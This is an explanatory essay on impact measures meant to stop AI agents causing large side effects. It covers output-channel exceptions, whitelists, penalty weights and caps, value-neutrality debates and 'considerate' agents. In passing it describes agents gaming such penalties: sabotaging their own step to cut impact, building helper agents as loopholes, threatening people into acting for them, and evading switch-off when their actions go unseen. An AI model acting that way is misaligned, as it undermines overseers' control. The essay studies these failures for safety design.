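If an AI cures cancer, millions of people will live longer, feel better, have more children and use more resources than they otherwise would have. These are huge changes, and they are the reason for wanting a cure. But suppose the cure is an artificial organism that destroys tumours and then keeps copying itself until it consumes the biosphere. Unless an impact measure can distinguish that destruction from the effects people wanted, the agent will either release the organism or leave the patients to die.

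Exempting everything that follows from success would allow too much. Lindner and colleagues propose a causal graph that exempts whatever is downstream of the goal. This graph can separate the effects of a car being pink from the effects of the method that made it pink. But if the pink coat itself consists of tiny self-copying machines, the graph can't separate the danger from the finished job. Designers could exempt only the good consequences, but then they would have to specify which consequences are good, which an impact measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

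Yudkowsky considers penalizing the agent only for unusual effects and ignoring those that most successful plans share, a rule that could be defined without reference to human values. Most ways of painting a car pink lead people to notice that it is pink, but only a few release machines that keep spreading. Similarly, almost any cure for cancer leaves more people alive, but very few consume the biosphere.

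Yudkowsky isn't sure that this captures the real difference, and "most" is hard to define. Suppose a designer counts 900 cures that use drugs and 100 that use self-copying organisms. If she counts 100 genetic variants of each organism separately, 10,000 of the 10,900 cures use an organism, so the spread of such organisms becomes a normal effect of curing cancer.

An agent that aimed for typical effects could also cause problems when shutting down a nuclear plant. If most ways of shutting it down release a little radiation, the agent would have a reason to release the typical amount rather than none, but people would want it to release less. Penalizing only unusually large effects would remove that reason, but it would also penalize a cancer cure that saved an unusually large number of patients. The designer has to make a value judgement to know that more survivors are better and more radiation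 is worse.

Some desired effects are also so large that they would dominate the impact measure. Yudkowsky imagines using a low-impact AI for one step in a plan to stop a later AI from turning the Earth, and eventually other galaxies, into paperclips. If saving those galaxies counts as impact, the AI's other effects are trivial by comparison. The AI could then reduce its penalty by carrying out its step in the way least likely to work.

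### Making exceptions for chosen effects

Armstrong and Levinstein start from the observation that designers can't list every bad effect in advance but usually have a much clearer idea of the good one they want. They therefore keep the penalty and make a narrow exception to it. In their simplest version, the exception covers a single message, O, that the AI sends. The coarse-graining penalty becomes

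R = max_w |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

The penalty compares V_w, the long list of variables describing a world, when the AI starts (X) and when it doesn't. If the AI doesn't start, another device sends a random message, which has a tiny chance of being identical to the AI's message, O. The comparison assumes that it is identical, so both sides contain the same message and whatever people do after reading it. The penalty therefore covers only what the AI does by other routes, such as copying itself onto the internet. Armstrong and Levinstein call this an unsafe output channel because the penalty doesn't limit what the message says, which could include instructions for building an organism that consumes the biosphere.

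A second version also restrains the message. Suppose people want the AI to pick the best of 1,000 stocks, and if the AI doesn't start, they pick one at random. After a year, they announce "the AI's advice was good" if the chosen stock outperformed all the others. The penalty compares only worlds in which they make this announcement. Without the AI, they would make it one time in 1,000, by luck. The AI may raise that probability as far as it can, but the world in which its advice succeeds must resemble one in which people were lucky. If the AI wrecked the other 999 companies to make its choice perform best, the two worlds would look very different. The announcement must not be the AI's goal, because the AI could achieve that goal by forcing people to make it.

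The third version uses two AIs to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for the Earth. One chooses the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each cares only about worlds in which the other never started. In those worlds the laser misses no matter what the remaining AI does, so supplying the correct coordinate has almost no impact. Both AIs therefore supply their correct coordinates, and the laser hits the asteroid. Each AI still has a reason not to do anything else drastic, such as escaping.

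This works only if neither AI finds out that the other is running. Two robots that met would each have to keep acting as if the other were switched off, and Armstrong and Levinstein can't say what the robots would do. They consider having each AI learn general rules, such as "don't take over the world", in the worlds where the other AI is off, and then follow those rules when it is on. But "do nothing if the other AI is off, and start a nuclear war if it is on" is also a low-impact rule in the worlds where the other AI is off, and they know of no easy way to exclude such artificial rules.

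### Listing the changes an agent may make

Designers can also write a *whitelist*, a list of changes the agent may make without penalty. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed an early version in *Worrying about the Vase*. The agent sorts the objects around it into kinds, such as vases and boxes, and incurs a penalty when an object changes in a way the list doesn't permit.

The advantage of a whitelist of permitted changes is that omissions are usually safe. If a designer forgets to permit breaking eggs, the agent won't make an omelette, but if she instead lists prohibited changes and forgets vases, the agent may break one. A whitelist also forbids, by default, any new kinds of change that a more capable AI could make.

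But the whitelist has to include every change that a useful plan might need. With only 30 kinds of object, there are 870 ways for one kind to turn into another, and the agent can't use a solution that none of its designers anticipated. The same change may also be fine in one place and harmful in another. Putting a vase on a conveyor belt is part of the job in a vase factory, but it destroys the vase if the belt ends in a drop. A whitelist that handled both cases would need information about what each belt does.

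Turner's first version also penalized forbidden changes that people made, which encouraged the agent to interfere with them (he called this *clinginess*). He later proposed penalizing only changes that wouldn't have happened without the agent's actions, and exempting what people choose to do in response. This leaves people free to break their own vases, but it also lets the agent avoid the penalty by threatening someone into breaking a vase for it. Turner came to doubt that any concise rule could distinguish a threat from ordinary influence without difficult value judgements.

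For a narrow task, the list might still be short. Yudkowsky suggests that people who ask for a cancer cure could permit two effects, that patients notice they feel healthier and that more people are alive and using resources, and penalize everything else. The agent can also help write the list. Lindner and colleagues describe a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the agent asks a human overseer which features of the world it may change, choosing the most informative questions.

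### How heavy should the penalty be?

Once designers have decided what counts as impact, they have to choose the penalty's weight. Suppose an agent has to drain a flooded field. It can pump the water into a ditch, or it can breach a flood bank, which is faster but floods a neighbour's land. Here are some invented scores:

| Plan | Reward | Impact | Score at weight 2 | Score at weight 1.4 | Score at weight 1 |
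|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pump | 6 | 4 | −2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Breach the bank | 10 | 7 | −4 | 0.2 | 3 |

At a weight of 2, the agent does nothing and the field stays flooded. At a weight of 1, it floods the neighbour. It chooses the pump only at weights between about 1.33 and 1.5.

Armstrong and Levinstein discuss starting with a very heavy penalty and gradually reducing it until the agent acts. They don't consider this especially safe, because a designer might take a million steps through weights at which the agent does nothing and then skip the safe range with the next step. This happens in the example if she keeps halving the weight, from 4 to 2 to 1. Reducing it by a tenth each time would bring her to about 1.39, where the agent uses the pump, but she wouldn't know beforehand that she needed such small steps.

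Sometimes there is no safe range. As the weight falls, the first plan to score above zero is the one with the most reward per unit of impact. Pumping earns 1.5 points per unit and breaching the bank earns about 1.43. If the breach had an impact of 6 instead of 7, it would earn about 1.67. The agent would then switch directly from doing nothing to flooding the neighbour as the weight fell, and no weight would make it choose the pump.

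Raising a limit on impact gradually avoids this fault. The designer starts with a limit of zero and raises it in small steps until the agent first completes the task. At a limit of 4, the agent can use the pump but can't yet breach the bank. Turner made a similar argument for AUP, claiming that the first successful plan will have only the impact the task requires. The steps need to be small because raising the limit straight from 0 to 8 would make both plans available at once.

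But this procedure finds the plan with the lowest *measured* impact, which may not be the least harmful one. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction releases 10 tonnes of oxygen and another releases 1 tonne of poison. As the limit rises, the poisonous reaction becomes available first. Changing the weight doesn't help, because any weight low enough to let the plant run also allows the poison. A plan that uses a loophole, such as building a helper, would also tend to become available early, because its measured impact is low.

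The weight also has to convert units, for example from tonnes of waste into points of reward. Turner and colleagues interpret the weight as a measure of how badly the designers think they may have specified the reward. This suggests when to raise the weight, but not what number to choose. Overman and Bayati's system adjusts its own weight, but only after someone has detected harm.

### Should the penalty have a maximum?

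Armstrong and Levinstein cap the task's utility but not the penalty, which keeps growing with the damage. They want it to be fairly easy for the AI to get close to the cap.

Yudkowsky's warning about tiny probabilities of vast penalties applies to any penalty without a limit. Suppose an agent thinks watering a plant has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a disaster with a penalty of a quadrillion points. The expected penalty is 1,000 points, so the agent won't water the plant for a reward of 1. If the disaster is just as likely when the agent does nothing, the agent may devote all its effort to making it even less likely. A more intelligent agent can imagine more of these disasters, so the problem might not appear until late in development. Yudkowsky requires that penalties not grow faster than their probabilities shrink, and the simplest way to ensure this is to cap them. With a cap of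 1,000 points, the one-in-a-trillion disaster adds only a billionth of a point to the expected penalty.

A maximum penalty has a drawback, because it determines how much risk the agent will accept. If the maximum is 1,000 points, an agent that can gain 1 point will accept a chance of catastrophe just below 1 in 1,000. Over 1,000 such tasks, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%. Raising the maximum to a million reduces that probability to about 0.1%, while the far-fetched disaster still adds only a millionth of a point. Whatever the maximum is, an agent that has reached it has no further reason to limit its impact.

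The two positions are closer than they sound, because both require the worst penalty to be far larger than anything the agent could gain from its task. They differ about whether the penalty should keep rising beyond that point. Armstrong and Levinstein's general rule is that it should, but their coarse-graining penalty can't exceed 1 before weighting. For an agent that can consider endless improbable disasters, a very high maximum seems safer than no maximum.

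### Objectivity, safety and usefulness

AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that it is hard for an impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe, and still leave the AI enough freedom to do useful work. The first two are easy to achieve together. Suppose the task is worth at most 1 point and every action except doing nothing carries a penalty of 2. This measure contains no human values and prevents every catastrophe the agent could cause by acting, but the agent never does anything.

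To show why the third is difficult, Shah imagines a world in which people value human superiority at board games above almost everything else. A program that beats the best human Go players would be a catastrophe there, though it is an achievement in our world. The physical events are the same in both worlds, so a measure that doesn't take values into account must give them the same score. It will therefore either forbid a useful program in our world or permit a catastrophe in the other.

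Turner objects that actual human goals aren't like those in Shah's example. People could switch the Go program off and be the best players again, whereas real catastrophes destroy their ability to achieve many different goals. Another participant in the discussion replies that some harms, such as extreme suffering, matter even if everyone recovers afterwards. Shah's example shows that no value-free measure can be safe and useful for every conceivable set of values. It leaves open whether one could work for the values people actually have, and Shah says he hasn't proved his claim.

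He does predict, however, that AUP with a heavy penalty weight would prevent catastrophes along with most interesting plans, and that a weight light enough to allow interesting plans would also allow catastrophes. The experiments in gridworlds and SafeLife are too small to test this prediction.

A critic of AUP argued that if an agent is allowed to have an effect as large as saving a city from an earthquake, it is also allowed to have an effect as large as causing one. Turner answered that an agent rewarded for saving people would gain nothing by causing the disaster, and that it would also avoid doing anything that made people more likely to switch it off. The critic pointed out that the risk of being switched off deters the agent only if people can find out what it did.

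Krakovna also doubts that a value-free measure could be useful. On the podcast AXRP (2021), she described an example from Armstrong in which an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but people might mind if it is some special kind. Krakovna wasn't sure how much she liked the example, but she doesn't think independence from values matters much in itself. Designers can include preferences in how they describe the world, or in how much weight they give to each option the agent might destroy. She suggested that a separate low-impact term might make the agent's reward easier for people to interpret than a reward learned all at once.

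An agent can sometimes get this information without asking people. Lindner and colleagues mention a 2019 method by Shah and others that infers what people care about from how they have already arranged the world. An intact vase in the middle of a busy room, for example, suggests that people have been walking around it. But Lindner and colleagues warn that a measure that ignores the difference between good and bad effects discourages welcome surprises. If the AI at the chemical plant discovered a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the measure would penalize the AI for using it.

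### Counting what happens to other people's goals

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give up independence from values more openly. AUP and relative reachability measure the agent's own options, so they miss the harm when a robot keeps the only key to a printing press. Alamdari and colleagues instead reward the agent for how well others can do after it has finished. When it reaches its final state, s′, it receives

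α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

r₁ is the agent's own reward for its last step. Each V is a possible value function, which gives the total reward that others can expect from s′ onward, and P(V) is the probability that V is the correct one. The coefficients α₁ and α₂, which the researchers call "caring coefficients", set how much weight the agent gives to its own reward and to that of others.

One experiment tested a version of this in a gridworld where two agents worked at the same time. Both had to fetch wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory, then make a box and leave. The first agent learned its behaviour, and the second followed fixed rules. Each step deducted 1 point, and the second agent lost 100 if it couldn't finish.

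| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between about 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

At the lowest weights, the first agent left with the key. At slightly higher weights, it gave up 1 extra point to return the key, which saved the second agent 90 points. At weights above 1, it waited and let the second agent use the key first. The middle range is wide, unlike the range of safe weights for draining the field, because the first agent lost so little by returning the key.

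Caring a great deal about one person can lead the agent to restrict another. In another example, someone loses 20 points whenever anyone crosses their garden. The agent takes a longer path if it gives the owner a weight of 1, but at a weight of 10 it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which makes a third person walk further too. An ordinary impact penalty would have discouraged the fence.

The designers also have to decide how to combine people's interests. In another example, the agent plays with a doll and then leaves it somewhere for others. If the agent maximizes the average value for them, it puts the doll close to most of them. If it considers only the worst case, it moves the doll closer to whoever is furthest away. If it counts only losses relative to the starting state and ignores improvements, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one person.

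Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't solved how to learn realistic value functions, or how to compare people whose rewards are on different scales. An agent that expects to lose points for the state it leaves behind may put off finishing. The researchers prove that it will finish if it loses points at every step, future rewards count as much as present ones, and some policy is certain to reach the end. Their main set-up assumes that others act only after the agent has stopped, which may suit a household robot that works while everyone is out.

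*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes an agent that needs less information about other people. It estimates what an action is worth to someone else by imagining itself in that person's position. This works only if the other person wants some of the same things, and the researchers expect the method to complement impact measures, not replace them. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) presents consideration for others' future wellbeing and agency as a way for AI to respect people with different values.

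### Uses that don't need a complete solution

Shah's three requirements conflict most when a single number is the only basis for every decision. If the measure is used only to flag actions for review, people can supply the missing judgement. Lindner and colleagues suggest a similar use during training, with the agent asking its designer for feedback when an action has a high penalty, particularly if the task reward favours that action. An agent that asked before breaching the flood bank could learn something about its designer's values from the answer.

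Narrow tasks also reduce the conflict because their intended effects are small. Someone who wants one car painted needs few exceptions and loses little if the agent sometimes refuses.

*Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* describes a use for AUP other than limiting side effects. With some changes, AUP's mathematics could test whether an optimisation method systematically serves some goals better than others. Developers could then check that an AI system wouldn't give people with certain values an advantage over its other users.

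Perhaps the best case for an incomplete measure is that it offers protection while people work out how to teach an AI their values. A mistake in the learned values does less damage if the agent can make only small changes before someone corrects it. Turner also hopes that low-impact agents could answer technical questions, including how to align more powerful AI. He acknowledges that using their answers wouldn't be low impact, so designers would again need an exception for the output.

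But people may need much more from AI during that period, such as help negotiating treaties, managing new technologies and improving institutions while other AI systems change the world quickly. Such help is meant to have a large impact. Things could also go badly wrong through many moderate changes, without any single drastic plan. Turner replies that limiting each agent's influence would slow those changes down. That requires most developers to accept the limits, and a developer whose competitors ignore them has a commercial reason to ignore them too.
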